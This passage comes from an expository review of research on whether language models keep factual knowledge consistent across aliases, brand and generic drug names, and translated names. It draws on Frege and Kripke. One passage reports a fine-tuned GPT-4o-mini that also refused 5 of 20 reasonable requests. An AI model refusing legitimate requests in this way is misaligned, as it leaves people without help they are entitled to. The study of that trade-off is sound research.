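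Nishida and colleagues tested 13 models. Ten came from families with public training text: four sizes of Pythia, two of OpenSciRef and four of OLMo 2, the largest of which has 32 billion parameters. The other three were Qwen 3 30B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini. All 13 are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

### How often the name changes the result

Nishida and colleagues call a pair of questions consistent if the model gets both right or both wrong. In a pilot with 14,489 pairs, Pythia-12B was inconsistent on 23.7%. The other 76.3% were consistent, but in most of those the model didn't know the answer under either name.

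| Pythia-12B in the pilot | Right under the canonical name | Wrong under the canonical name |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the alias | 4,285 | 608 |
| Wrong under the alias | 2,821 | 6,775 |

Pythia-12B was right under the canonical name in 7,106 pairs, and in 4,285 of those it was also right under the alias, a closure rate of 60%. The rate was higher in the other direction, with 88% of the facts it got right under the alias also right under the canonical name.

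In the main experiment, every kind of model sometimes switched between right and wrong answers when only the name changed. Larger models were usually more consistent than smaller ones in the same family, but even the strongest models tested, including GPT-4o-mini, were not fully consistent.

Models performed best with aliases that were spelling variants and worst with alternative names and abbreviations, with typical errors generally in between. Initialisms such as "NYT" were especially hard. Long versions of a name were easier, and Nishida and colleagues suggest this is because some retain words that help the model recall the fact.

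Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipediaリダイレクト情報を活用したエンティティベース質問応答データセットの構築*, tested Pythia-12B on an earlier version of the dataset, which had 10,401 facts. Their counts give a closure rate in each direction for each type.

| Type of alias | Example | From canonical name to alias | From alias to canonical name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative names and abbreviations | "Alfred Allendale" for Theodore Hook | 68.6% | 78.1% |
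| Spelling variants | "Beesleys Point Bridge" for Beesley's Point Bridge | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| Typical errors | "Karl Pavano" for Carl Pavano | 71.3% | 86.0% |
| All | | 79.8% | 87.9% |

The overall 79.8% is well above the pilot's 60%, but the two tests used different facts and scored answers differently (the 2025 test required an exact match). The mix of names also matters, since more than half of the aliases in the 2025 test were spelling variants, which are easy. A single closure rate for "other names" therefore depends as much on which names were collected as on the model.

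Pythia-12B answered "baseball" for "Carl Pavano" but "ice hockey" for the misspelling "Karl Pavano", even though the names differ by only one letter, no more than many spelling variants do. This is possibly because published text often leaves out an accent or a full stop but seldom misspells a particular player's name in a particular way, so the model saw such errors less often in training. The 71.3% for errors is based on only 181 facts, though, and is not reliably different from the 68.6% for alternative names.

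### Names that give the answer away

Many names in RedirectQA contain clues about what they refer to, unlike the names for the planet in Frege's examples. A sample of the 2025 version on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, includes a question about which country the 1995–96 Cupa României is in. The competition's alias differs only in the kind of dash between the years. A model that has never come across this competition could guess "Romania" from either name, and the pair would count towards closure. Part of the advantage of spelling variants probably comes from questions like this. Abbreviations have the opposite effect. Pythia-12B correctly gave the genre of "Neverwinter Nights 2: Mysteries of Westgate" as RPG, but answered "action" for "NWN2:MOW", which contains none of the words that might have suggested a role-playing game.

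Names that hint at the answer also make it harder to interpret cases where a model answers correctly only for the alias. Pythia-12B gave the correct sport for Pepillo II but not for José García Castro, the same man. In the 2025 test it called George Clanton a boxer but correctly called Mirror Kisses, another of his stage names, a singer. Nishida and colleagues think "George Clanton" is the better-known name because more of the albums released under it have their own Wikipedia articles. They conclude that a model doesn't always recall the most about someone under the name people know best. They may be right, but the model may have guessed both times and done better with "Mirror Kisses" because it sounds like a musical act, while "George Clanton" gives no hint of a profession.

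Some apparent failures come from ambiguous names. Wikipedia's article on a Canadian supermarket is titled "Food City (Canada)". The 2025 dataset left out "(Canada)" in the question "In what country is Food City?", so a model that named another country might have been answering about a different shop. For the 2026 version, Nishida and colleagues removed canonical names that several things in Wikidata share, and aliases that are also the main label of something else. This helps, but 977 of the remaining aliases are surnames and 395 are given names, which many people can share.

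None of this explains the whole effect. Nothing in the name "Jack Back" suggests acting, and "Theodore Hook" sounds no more like a Londoner's name than "Alfred Allendale" does, yet Pythia-12B gave Hook's birthplace as London and Allendale's as New York. An experimenter could measure the remaining effect by testing only unambiguous personal names that give no clue to the person's work or origins.

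### One store per name, or one per person

If a model stored facts separately under each name, a training sentence that used the name Pelé would not help it answer questions about Edson Arantes do Nascimento. The model would have to learn his occupation again from sentences that use his birth name. If it stored facts under the person, it could learn them from sentences using either name. Nishida and colleagues looked for signs of either arrangement in how often names occur in the training text.

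They used a program that finds names in text and matches them to Wikipedia articles. For the Pythia and OpenSciRef models they searched the Pile, a collection of about 300 billion tokens on which both families were trained. For OLMo 2 they searched a 10% sample of its training text. For each name they counted two things:

- the name's own frequency, which is how often the text refers to the thing by exactly that name
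- the total frequency, which is how often the text refers to the thing by any name

Suppose two people have birth names that occur equally often, but one is also famous under a stage name. If the model stores what it knows separately under each name, it should know both people equally well under their birth names, because the extra text about the famous one uses the stage name. More generally, once we account for how often a name occurs, the total frequency of all the person's names should make no further difference. If all of a person's names share one store, that total should matter instead, and the frequency of the individual name should add nothing.

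A simple correlation cannot test this, because the two frequencies rise and fall together. A partial correlation can. We first predict accuracy from the name's own frequency with a straight line, and predict the total frequency from it in the same way. Each prediction leaves an error, and the partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of errors. In terms of ordinary correlations,

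ρ(X, Y | Z) = (ρ_XY − ρ_XZ ρ_YZ) ÷ √((1 − ρ_XZ²)(1 − ρ_YZ²))

where X is the total frequency, Y is accuracy and Z is the name's own frequency. Nishida and colleagues used the logarithms of the frequencies. For Pythia-12B they found these partial correlations with accuracy:

| Pythia-12B | All names | Canonical names | Aliases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total frequency, allowing for the name's own | 0.142 | 0.148 | 0.146 |
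| Name's own frequency, allowing for the total | 0.074 | −0.009 | 0.064 |

If a model stored knowledge strictly separately for each name, the first row would be zero, and if it shared all knowledge across names, the second row would be zero. For aliases, neither row is zero. The first row is evidence against separate storage, and the total frequency kept a significant positive partial correlation for aliases in all ten models with public training text. The name's own frequency did so in eight of them. Nishida and colleagues conclude that knowledge is partly shared across names.

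These correlations are very small. Squaring 0.146 gives about 0.02, so the total frequency accounts for about 2% of the variation in accuracy that the name's own frequency leaves unexplained. For the largest OLMo 2 model, the correlation for aliases is 0.065, which accounts for less than 0.5%. The correlations are small partly because accuracy on each item can only be 0, ½ or 1, depending on how many of the two wordings the model got right, and frequency could never predict such a coarse score very closely. The analysis also covers only about a seventh of the dataset, because Nishida and colleagues had to leave out every name that their program did not find in the text.

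A small correlation can still refute a prediction of zero, but only if nothing else produces it. At least two other mechanisms could link total frequency to accuracy under an alias.

The first is that the counts are inexact. If a program miscounts a rare alias, the total may be a better guide to how often the alias really occurred, and it would then predict accuracy even with separate storage. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, point out that "Buffalo" can mean the city or its American football team, and that a text may later call the team "the Bills" or just "the team". When they retrieved passages about particular things by searching for strings, as few as 27% of the passages were about the right thing, compared with over 97% for their own method, which resolves such references first. Nishida and colleagues' program also resolves names to articles, so it should do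 better than a string search. When Nishida and colleagues repeated the analysis with only those aliases that occurred more than ten times, the correlation with total frequency remained.

Second, one sentence can use both names. A biography that begins "Edson Arantes do Nascimento, known as Pelé, was a Brazilian footballer" teaches a model to associate the occupation with the birth name. Famous people have more such biographies. The relevant count is how often the text states the fact alongside the alias, and neither frequency measures that. A model that stores facts separately under each name could therefore do better on the aliases of famous people without transferring any knowledge from one name to the other.

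Partial sharing is still the more natural reading, but frequencies alone cannot establish it. A stronger test would be to invent people with two names each, train a model on statements that both names belong to the same person and on a fact about each person that appears under only one name, and then ask for that fact using the other name.

Gottesman and colleagues had some control over the training text. They trained twelve models of up to a billion parameters on a copy of Wikipedia in which they had marked what each name, pronoun or description referred to. The models learned facts better when the text named the thing explicitly. So even if a model stores facts learned under different names together, it doesn't learn equally well from every way of referring to a thing.

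### Two names inside the network

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* studies the same question using a model's internal activity. For sentences that mention a person, place or team, it records that activity at the last token of the name and checks whether mentions of one thing form a cluster apart from mentions of other things. A score of 1 would mean perfect clusters. When things had several names, five models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3 8B, scored between 0.66 and 0.8, well above word vectors that ignore context.

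The score fell when the names had few letters in common. Llama-2 7B scored about 0.5 for names as different as "Saski Baskonia" and "Taugrés", which refer to the same Spanish basketball team. This fits the pattern in RedirectQA, where a changed accent does little harm but a new name does a lot. The clusters in Llama-2 7B were also much clearer in an early layer, the eighth, than at the start or towards the end. The paper suggests that later layers mainly predict the next word, which may make it less clear who the current word refers to.

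These scores probably overstate how much the names share when a model answers a question. The mentions came in full sentences, which often make clear who or what the name refers to, whereas "What is Jack Back's occupation?" gives only the name. The method also compresses the activity along the directions that best separate the labelled things, so it can find information that the model doesn't necessarily use when it recalls a fact.

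### Does the model accept the identity?

Nishida and colleagues also tested whether Pythia-12B accepts the identities, with questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" For each true pair they added two false ones. In one they changed a random character of a name, and in the other they substituted another, similar thing.

Pythia-12B was right about 33.4% of the true pairs and 71.1% of the false ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 52.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that ignored the names and answered "no" 70% of the time would get almost the same scores.

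The results don't support treating most of Pythia-12B's failures under an alias as possible Frege cases, even though the model appears to accept few of these identities. It was right about only 30.5% of the true pairs that involved spelling variants, yet models are more consistent with these than with any other kind of alias. So either the model can apply what it learned under one spelling to the other without affirming that they name the same thing, or its "no" does not reflect what it has learned about the names. Initialisms and long names support the same conclusion, since balanced accuracy was similar for the two although models were much more consistent with long names.

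The test may be unreliable. Pythia-12B was not trained to answer questions, and such a model can favour "no" whatever the subject. The questions also require knowing what kind of name something is, so a model could know that NYT is The New York Times and still answer wrongly because of the word "initialism". Some of the false pairs are not clearly false. Changing one letter of "Stan Coveleski" at random produces what most readers would take for a misspelling of his name, yet the real misspelling "Stan Covaleski" counts as a true pair.

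Nishida and colleagues compare the two tests type by type, so we can't say how many of Pythia-12B's 2,821 failures in the pilot are candidates for Frege cases and how many are failures to use an identity that the model accepts. Sorting them would require comparing the tests pair by pair, for example by checking whether the model accepts that Jack Back is David Guetta and whether it then gets his occupation right.

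### Newer models

RedirectQA is in English and draws on an encyclopedia, so its figures may not carry over to translated names or the names of drugs. They may also not carry over to the leading models, which have stored far more facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates facts that a model has not stored from facts that it has stored but cannot recall. According to Google Research's blog post of the same name, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts in the test but still failed to recall 26% to 34% directly. The study did not test aliases, but its results suggest that if such a model misses a fact under an alias, it has most likely stored the fact but cannot recall it from that name.

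When the models could reason first, the share they failed to recall fell to 11% or 12%. Reasoning should particularly help with aliases, because the model can write down the more familiar name before it answers. RedirectQA gave the models almost no chance to do this, since Nishida and colleagues scored only the first line of a short answer.

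## Brand names and generic names of medicines

Most medicines have at least two names. The generic name, such as acetaminophen, belongs to the active substance, and a brand name, such as Tylenol, belongs to a product that contains it. Medical texts mostly use generic names, but patients often use brand names. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examines mental health advice from language models. Among replies that mentioned the antidepressant sertraline, 17% of those to clinicians and 35% of those to patients used the brand name Zoloft. Most of the Indian outpatient prescriptions in *RxScribe Bench* (2026) give only the brand name, so a model has to know which substance the brand contains. If a model knows about a dangerous interaction under only one of a drug's names, it may fail to warn a patient who uses the other.

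### Where the names come apart

Brand and generic names are coreferential for most clinical purposes but not all, unlike "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento", which always refer to the same man. Ozempic and Wegovy both contain semaglutide, but regulators license Ozempic for type 2 diabetes and Wegovy for weight loss, at different doses. A patient may also be allergic to an inactive ingredient in a generic version, which *Comparing Generic Drug Markets in Europe and the United States* gives as a legitimate reason to prescribe the brand. Closely related brands can also contain different drugs. Tavist contains clemastine and Tavist ND contains loratadine, and several models in *DrugRAG* (2025) repeatedly confused the two.

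If a question is about dose, formulation or licensed use, the right answer may depend on which name the question uses, so a model that gives different answers for the two names may be right both times. A fair test of closure has to leave such questions out.

### RABBITS

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) built the first systematic test, RABBITS, in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*. They took 2,271 generic names and 6,961 brand names from RxNorm, a US database. After removing names that are also ordinary words, such as "today" and "perform", they automatically swapped names in two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA.

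Two physicians read the results and found many bad swaps. Some put the brand name of a skin cream into a question about an intravenous drug, or replaced half the name of a combination drug. Others used veterinary brands, or treated substances the body makes, such as insulin, as medicines. The team then used GPT-4o to filter out unsuitable brands, and a physician chose one brand for each remaining generic name, which left 525 pairs. The physicians read the newly swapped questions and removed any that were still ambiguous or inconsistent, leaving 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA.

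Exam questions overwhelmingly use generic names. RABBITS has 1,442 swaps from generic to brand but only 29 from brand to generic, so Gallifant and colleagues report results only for generic-to-brand swaps. Of the 23 models they tested, 21 did worse with brand names, and the average loss was about four percentage points.

| Model | Original names | Brand names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 87.4% |
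| Claude 3 Opus | 86.1% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.6% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 69.4% | 73.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 65.4% | 56.9% |
| Phi-1 | 23.4% | 22.9% |

Phi-1's accuracy had little room to fall because it was already near the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The proprietary models usually lost less accuracy than the open ones, but their scores are odd. GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the original questions correctly, well above GPT-4o, which is hard to believe. Gallifant and colleagues report an overall drop of 1 to 10%, though two models lost about 12 points on MedMCQA alone.

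The reported accuracy scores set an upper limit on the closure rate but don't measure it directly. Llama 3 70B answered 272 of the MedMCQA questions correctly with the original names and 232 with brand names, so at most 232 of the 272 correct answers, or about 85%, stayed correct after the names changed.

### Explaining the drop

When Gallifant and colleagues asked the models to match brand and generic names in multiple-choice questions, the larger models got over 97% right. Recognising a pair in a list is easier than recalling it unprompted, but the result still contrasts with the one for aliases of people and organisations, where Pythia-12B could hardly tell true pairs from false ones. Because the larger models could match nearly all the drug names, few of their failures can be Frege cases.

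Another possible cause is contamination, where the test questions appeared in the training text. A model that has memorised a question may get it wrong when a name changes. The best evidence comes from versions of Llama 3 8B that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine. With brand names, the original model's score fell from 60% to 53%, while that of the highest-scoring fine-tuned version fell from 85% to 70%. The swap removed about a third of the gain from fine-tuning, as one would expect if the fine-tuned model had partly learned the wording of the tests.

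The comparison between the two exams is harder to interpret. Gallifant and colleagues searched Dolma, an open training collection, for eight-token stretches of the questions. They put contamination at 99% for MedQA's test questions and 34% for MedMCQA's, yet models lost more accuracy on MedMCQA. They think contamination explains this difference too, presumably because a model can recognise a memorised question from the words that stay the same. Contamination would then cause fragility in one case and hide it in the other. They also point to OLMo 1.7 7B, trained only on Dolma, which lost three points on MedMCQA and none on MedQA. But its original MedQA score was only 31%, which left little room for a drop.

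Brand names are also much rarer in training text. In the Pile, the median generic name occurs 28,074 times and the median brand name 19 times. If models store facts partly under particular names, as the study of aliases suggests, this rarity alone could produce a drop.

### Later tests

A language model can identify two names as belonging to the same drug and still comply with a request that treats them as different drugs. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five models requests that make sense only if the two names belong to different drugs, such as a request to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied for all 50 pairs of names. When allowed to refuse and prompted to recall the relevant facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 requests and correctly explained that the drugs were the same.

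A model that complies with such a request may be writing what the user asked for, rather than expressing a belief that the drugs differ. Still, the result shows that a model's knowledge that two names refer to the same drug can have no effect until something prompts the model to use it. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to refuse 300 requests of this kind. It then refused all 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the fine-tuning data, up from 12, and did similarly well with writers and their pseudonyms. It also refused 5 of 20 reasonable requests, so part of the gain may come from refusing more often in general.

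Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of large language model knowledge*, tested three OpenAI models on 1,000 interactions involving cancer drugs and found no significant difference between brand and generic names. But every model scored below 26% on these four-option questions, which is no better than guessing. The models showed little knowledge of the interactions under either name, so the lack of a difference is not evidence that knowledge carries over from one name to the other.

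In *ColdDDI*, the most recent study to swap drug names, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used other recorded names for the same drugs, not specifically brand names. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to predict whether two drugs interact, then replaced both names in 556 pairs that contained only drugs new to the model. When the prompt contained only the names, the model gave the same verdict 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from two independent coin tosses. Agreement rose to 85% when the prompt also listed facts about each drug, such as the enzymes that process it. The swap left these facts unchanged, so the model could rely on them instead of the names.

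None of these studies swapped drug names in tests of the leading models of 2026, which have far more pharmacy knowledge than the models tested. In *DrugRAG*, GPT-5 answered 92% of pharmacy questions correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B answered 46%. Greater knowledge may have reduced the brand-name penalty, but *DrugRAG* cannot confirm this because it used only one name per drug.

### When the name supplies the answer

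Generic names contain clues to a drug's class that brand names usually lack. Naming authorities give related drugs a shared affix, such as -pril for ACE inhibitors and -olol for beta blockers, two groups of drugs that lower blood pressure. Someone who has never heard of propranolol can tell from the ending that it is a beta blocker, but could not tell this from its brand name, Inderal. Nearly every swap in RABBITS replaced a generic name with a brand name, so part of the drop may come from removing these clues, though RABBITS was not designed to measure how much.

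Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, tested how much models infer from a drug name's affix alone. They made names such as "dimicillin" by attaching real affixes to meaningless stems, and control names such as "dimiglimto" with no real affix. Ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, chose a definition for each name from four options, including "non-existent drug", and answered questions about whether the drug worked for a particular condition. Models accepted the names with real affixes as drugs more readily than the controls, and some even accepted "tablecillin". In the multiple-choice task, larger models were more likely to choose the definition that the affix suggested.

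To see whether affixes also drive answers about real drugs, Mo and colleagues took 653 of them and replaced the stem, the affix or both with nonsense. Let p be the probability of the expected answer, with R for a real part of the name and N for a nonsense part, stem first. The difference p_RR − p_NN is the total effect of the real name, and they divide it into three shares:

- affix: (p_NR − p_NN) ÷ (p_RR − p_NN)
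- stem: (p_RN − p_NN) ÷ (p_RR − p_NN)
- whole name: (p_RR − p_NR − p_RN + p_NN) ÷ (p_RR − p_NN)

The shares add up to 1. Suppose the probability is 0.9 for the real name, 0.8 with only the affix real, 0.2 with only the stem real and 0.1 with neither. The affix accounts for 0.7 ÷ 0.8, or 88%, of the effect and the stem for 12%, so the whole-name share is zero. A large whole-name share means that the model needs both parts together, which is the best sign of knowledge about that specific drug. Mo and colleagues averaged each share over ten sets of nonsense parts. If the total effect was not reliably above 0.1, they classed the drug as having no signal.

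| Main source of the answer | Olmo 3, definition | Olmo 3, treatment | Qwen 2.5, definition | Qwen 2.5, treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 59% | 51% | 38% | 40% |
| Affix | 18% | 12% | 32% | 17% |
| Whole name | 18% | 26% | 24% | 29% |
| Stem or mixed | 5% | 10% | 6% | 15% |

Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), a post by the institute that develops Olmo 3, describes the first row as drugs for which the models showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge. The models have 7 billion parameters, and the drugs are examples from a list of affixes, not the medicines people ask about most. Rarity is only part of the explanation, since over 60% of the names occur at least a thousand times in Olmo 3's training text. More frequent drugs did tend to have larger whole-name shares, but the correlation was below 0.2. "No signal" can also mean that a model accepts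 almost any string as a medicine, which is why a medical version of Qwen had no signal for 73% of drugs in the treatment task.

An affix can also mislead. Antazoline is an antihistamine, but Olmo 3 described it as a drug that narrows blood vessels, which is what naphazoline does. Its affix share was 2.27, and a share above 1 means the model accepted invented names ending in -azoline more readily than the real one. People mix up similar generic names too, and *Linguistic Analysis of Generic-Generic Drug Name Pairs Prone to Wrong-Drug Errors* (Karet, 2023) analyses pairs that have led to such errors. Names made of ordinary words can also mislead. Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, asked models for the ingredients of 220 traditional Chinese medicines and found that they often inferred them from the name. When asked about medicines named after a herb, GPT-3.5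 would list only that herb.

### Telling the two kinds of failure apart

A generic name works partly like a description, because it carries information about the drug. A model may call propranolol a beta blocker because the name ends in "-olol", yet be unable to say what Inderal is, though Inderal is a brand name for the same drug. The model applied a rule about names, and that rule doesn't cover "Inderal". This is not a failure to carry over knowledge of the drug, since the model may have had none.

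An invented name with the same affix helps to separate the cases. Here the model has given the right answer under the generic name:

| Answer for an invented name with the same affix | Answer under the brand name | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the drug | Wrong | A failure of closure |
| Same answer as for the real drug | Wrong | The affix may have supplied the answer |
| Rejects the drug | Right | Knowledge of the drug under both names |
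| Same answer as for the real drug | Right | Either knowledge of the drug, or recalling the generic name and reading its affix |

The second and fourth rows remain uncertain because a model can know a drug well and still be misled by an invented name with the same affix. An experimenter can settle them by asking something the affix doesn't reveal, such as how propranolol differs from other beta blockers. Asking the model to explain its answer is less useful. Olmo 3 chose the right definition for 56 of 70 real drugs that Mo and colleagues had classed as affix-driven, but mentioned the affix in only three of its explanations.

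The matching test needs wrong options with the same affix as the right one. Otherwise, a model could pair Inderal with propranolol just by knowing that Inderal is a beta blocker and that the ending -olol marks beta blockers. Affixes also affect the test that states the identity in the prompt and asks the question again. Telling a model that Inderal is propranolol also gives it the ending -olol, so a right answer about the drug's class would not show that the model already knew it. That test therefore needs questions that can't be answered from the affix.

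Replacing brand names with generic ones would also help test whether models rely on affixes. If they do, their scores should improve on questions about a drug's class, but not on questions about facts specific to one drug. RABBITS has too few swaps of this kind to check, so someone would have to write exam questions that use brand names.

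## London and Londres: the same fact in two languages

Replacing "Inderal" with "propranolol" changes a drug's name but leaves the rest of an English question intact. Translating the question into French changes nearly every word, often including the names, though a good translation preserves the meaning. A model that can answer only one of the two versions is in a similar position to Pierre, whom the philosopher Saul Kripke described in 1979.

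### Pierre's two opinions

Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears good things about a city called "Londres" and sincerely says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London, where he learns English from his neighbours without translating anything into French. He comes to accept the sentence "London is not pretty". He doesn't take back what he said in French, because he thinks London and Londres are different cities.

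Kripke describes Pierre's beliefs using two principles, disquotation (the step from accepting a sentence to believing it) and the translation principle. As the University of Washington's *Kripke*, a course handout, explains it, if a sentence is true in its own language then any translation of it is true too. The puzzle follows in four steps:

1. Pierre accepts "Londres est jolie", so by disquotation the French sentence "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
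2. By the translation principle, "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is also true.
3. Pierre accepts "London is not pretty", so he believes that London is not pretty.
4. He rejects "London is pretty", so by Converse Disquotation he does not believe that London is pretty.

In steps 2 and 3, we attribute contradictory beliefs to Pierre, even though he may be a leading logician who would never knowingly hold them. Steps 2 and 4 together are worse, because we contradict ourselves about what Pierre believes.

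Frege can explain Anna's case, since "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" present the planet differently. Pierre's case is harder because the argument translates his sentence instead of swapping two names within a language, and a translation should keep the meaning of a sentence, not just what its words refer to. To block step 2, a follower of Frege would have to say that "London" and "Londres" differ in meaning, and that the standard translation of Pierre's sentence is therefore wrong. Timothy Williamson has discussed a similar difficulty with synonyms within one language.

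Kripke wanted to defend the view that names refer directly. Critics had objected that this view allows us to swap coreferential names in belief reports, which leads to Frege's puzzle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke replied that the same problem arises without any swap, so it cannot count against the view. The problem also arises without the translation principle. Peter has heard of a pianist called Paderewski and a politician called Paderewski, and doesn't realise that they are the same man. He may accept "Paderewski had musical talent" when he thinks of the pianist and reject it when he thinks of the politician, although the language and the name stay the same.

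Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, argues that Pierre's beliefs are consistent by describing a possible world that fits all of them. In that world, the English beautified Bristol and renamed it in honour of a Sir Ogdred Londer. The French called it "Londres" and praised it, while London decayed into slums. Pierre would not be surprised to learn that he lived in this world. Yet London is not pretty there, so the proposition that London is pretty is not quite what he believes. Lewis concludes that the words after "believes that" do not always express the content of the belief. This is compatible with the coarse-grained view that the content is a set of possible worlds.

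### One fact in seventeen languages

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested 12 models on 2,619 facts in 17 languages and eight scripts. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families and had 1 to 13 billion parameters. The first three families are trained on text in many languages, while OLMo is trained mainly on English. Each prompt gave three worked examples about other facts and then a question, such as where France's capital is. The examples and question were in the same language, and the model had to answer in it.

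Liu and colleagues calculated a consistency score for each of the 136 pairs of languages:

consistency = (number of facts right in both languages) ÷ (number right in at least one)

This score includes only facts that the model gets right in at least one language, so mistakes shared by both languages do not raise it. The score is stricter than a closure rate. Suppose a model gets 80 facts right in English and 60 in French, with 50 of them right in both. It gets 90 facts right in at least one language, so its consistency is 50 ÷ 90, or 56%. Its closure rate is 50 ÷ 60, or 83%, from French to English, and 50 ÷ 80, or 63%, from English to French.

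The table shows six of the 12 models. The last column is a closure rate, pooled over every pair of languages in both directions. It equals the share of facts right in both languages divided by the average accuracy.

| Model | Average accuracy | Consistency | Pooled closure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 73% | 78% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 74% | 85% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 65% | 67% | 80% |
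| Gemma 3 1B | 51% | 51% | 68% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 43% | 39% | 57% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 27% | 27% | 44% |

The best of these models carry their knowledge across languages fairly well, though not completely. OLMo 2 13B is the largest model in the set, but its closure rate is lower than the smallest Gemma's, so the mix of languages in training seems to matter at least as much as size. Liu and colleagues asked each question once per language, so we don't know how many facts a model would also have missed after a paraphrase in the same language. Some of the 12% that Gemma 3 12B missed is probably noise from rewording.

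### Translating a name as a way of accepting an identity

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models could translate the names in each fact. The prompt gave three names in, say, Japanese with their English equivalents, then a fourth name for the model to translate. They tested both directions of translation, for the subject of the fact (France) and for its object, the answer to the question (Paris).

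A model that translates "Londres" as "London" in effect treats the two as names for the same city. Translation therefore tests whether the model accepts the identity, and unlike yes-or-no questions about aliases, it gives no advantage to a model that tends to answer "no". But a model can sometimes pass by copying the name, since "Albert Einstein" is spelled the same way in English and French, or by working out the spelling from the sound. It can also fail by giving a correct variant that is missing from the answer key.

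In every model, the better the model translated subjects between two languages, the more consistent its answers in those languages tended to be. The correlation with consistency was above 0.7 for subject translation and above 0.5 for object translation. Some of this must come from a common cause, because a model trained on a lot of Hungarian will both translate Hungarian names better and know more facts in Hungarian. The link with objects is also partly built into the test, because a model has to write the object's name in both languages to be consistent. A model that doesn't know the Korean name for Paris will fail in Korean even if it knows the capital of France.

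Liu and colleagues then looked at individual facts. They counted a fact as aligned between two languages if the model correctly translated its subject or its object in at least one direction. Over 99% of the facts were aligned in both Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. Models recalled fewer than 10% of their unaligned facts correctly in both languages.

The significance of that 10% depends on the model. Gemma 3 12B failed to align only about 1,000 of 356,000 combinations of a fact and a pair of languages, too few to explain much of its inconsistency. OLMo 2 1B failed to align 41% of them, but it recalled only 12% of all facts in both languages, so a rate below 10% is only a small drop. Gemma 3 1B is the most informative case because it had about 21,000 unaligned combinations and recalled 35% of all facts in both languages. It was much less likely to get a fact right in both languages when it knew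 neither name in the other language.

The standard for alignment is also too lenient to detect a case like Pierre's. He speaks both languages, so he could presumably work out that "jolie" means "pretty". If that counted as translating the object, his opinion of London would be aligned, although he has never connected "London" with "Londres". A stricter test would require the model to translate the subject, because the question is about the subject.

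### Putting the English name in the question

If a model has the fact but can't connect the foreign name to it, supplying the English name should help. Liu and colleagues tried this by either replacing the subject with its English name, so that a Japanese question asked for the capital of "France", or keeping the Japanese name and adding "France" in brackets.

Adding the English name worked better than replacing the original name in all 12 models. Adding it raised consistency from 78% to 83% in Gemma 3 12B, from 51% to 60% in Gemma 3 1B and from 39% to 55% in OLMo 2 13B. In every model except OLMo 2 1B, it closed roughly 15% to 30% of the gap to perfect consistency. Replacing the name in OLMo 2 1B reduced consistency from 27% to 24%.

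So failure to recognize that the two names refer to the same subject explains at most a minority of these errors, because most of them remain when the prompt contains both names. The improvement doesn't show that the models lacked this knowledge, either. The name added in brackets is probably the one under which the model has read the most about the subject, so it could help even a model that already knows what the Japanese name refers to. Comparing subjects whose names the model had translated correctly with those it had not would separate the two explanations, but Liu and colleagues break the gains down only by model, language family and script.

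In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) started from Frege's theory of reference and translated only the subject's name, leaving the rest of the sentence in English. For example, they replaced "Paris" in "Paris is the capital of" with the city's Arabic or Tamil name, then compared the model's most likely continuations with those for the original. Across 52 languages, the continuations differed more when the language was less like English. In XLM-R and Llama 3, two of the three model families they tested, a difference in script mattered most.

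The answers to these questions are always in English, so difficulty writing Arabic or Tamil can't be the only cause of the models' errors. The models must also be worse at recalling facts when given the foreign name. But an Arabic name in an English sentence is unusual, and that alone may cause some of the errors.

### Removing a person from the Persian text

A model that knows a fact in two languages may have learned it separately from text in each. To measure how much knowledge transfers between languages, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, mixed with some English to keep it from forgetting what it had learned. They then repeated this with different parts of the Persian text removed.

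The test covered 500 facts, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton. For each fact, the model assigned a probability to five versions of a sentence, one with the right answer and four with wrong ones, and the most probable version counted as its choice. The wrong answers were deliberately close to the right one. For the birthplace of an Iranian, they were other large Iranian cities, so the model could not succeed just by associating a Persian name with Iran.

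| Persian training text | Right in Persian | Right in Persian, if right in English | Right in Persian, if wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Without sentences that contain both subject and answer | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Without any sentence that contains the subject | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| With neutral sentences in place of those about the subject | 28.0% | 35.6% | 19.7% |
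| Without a similar amount of random text | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |

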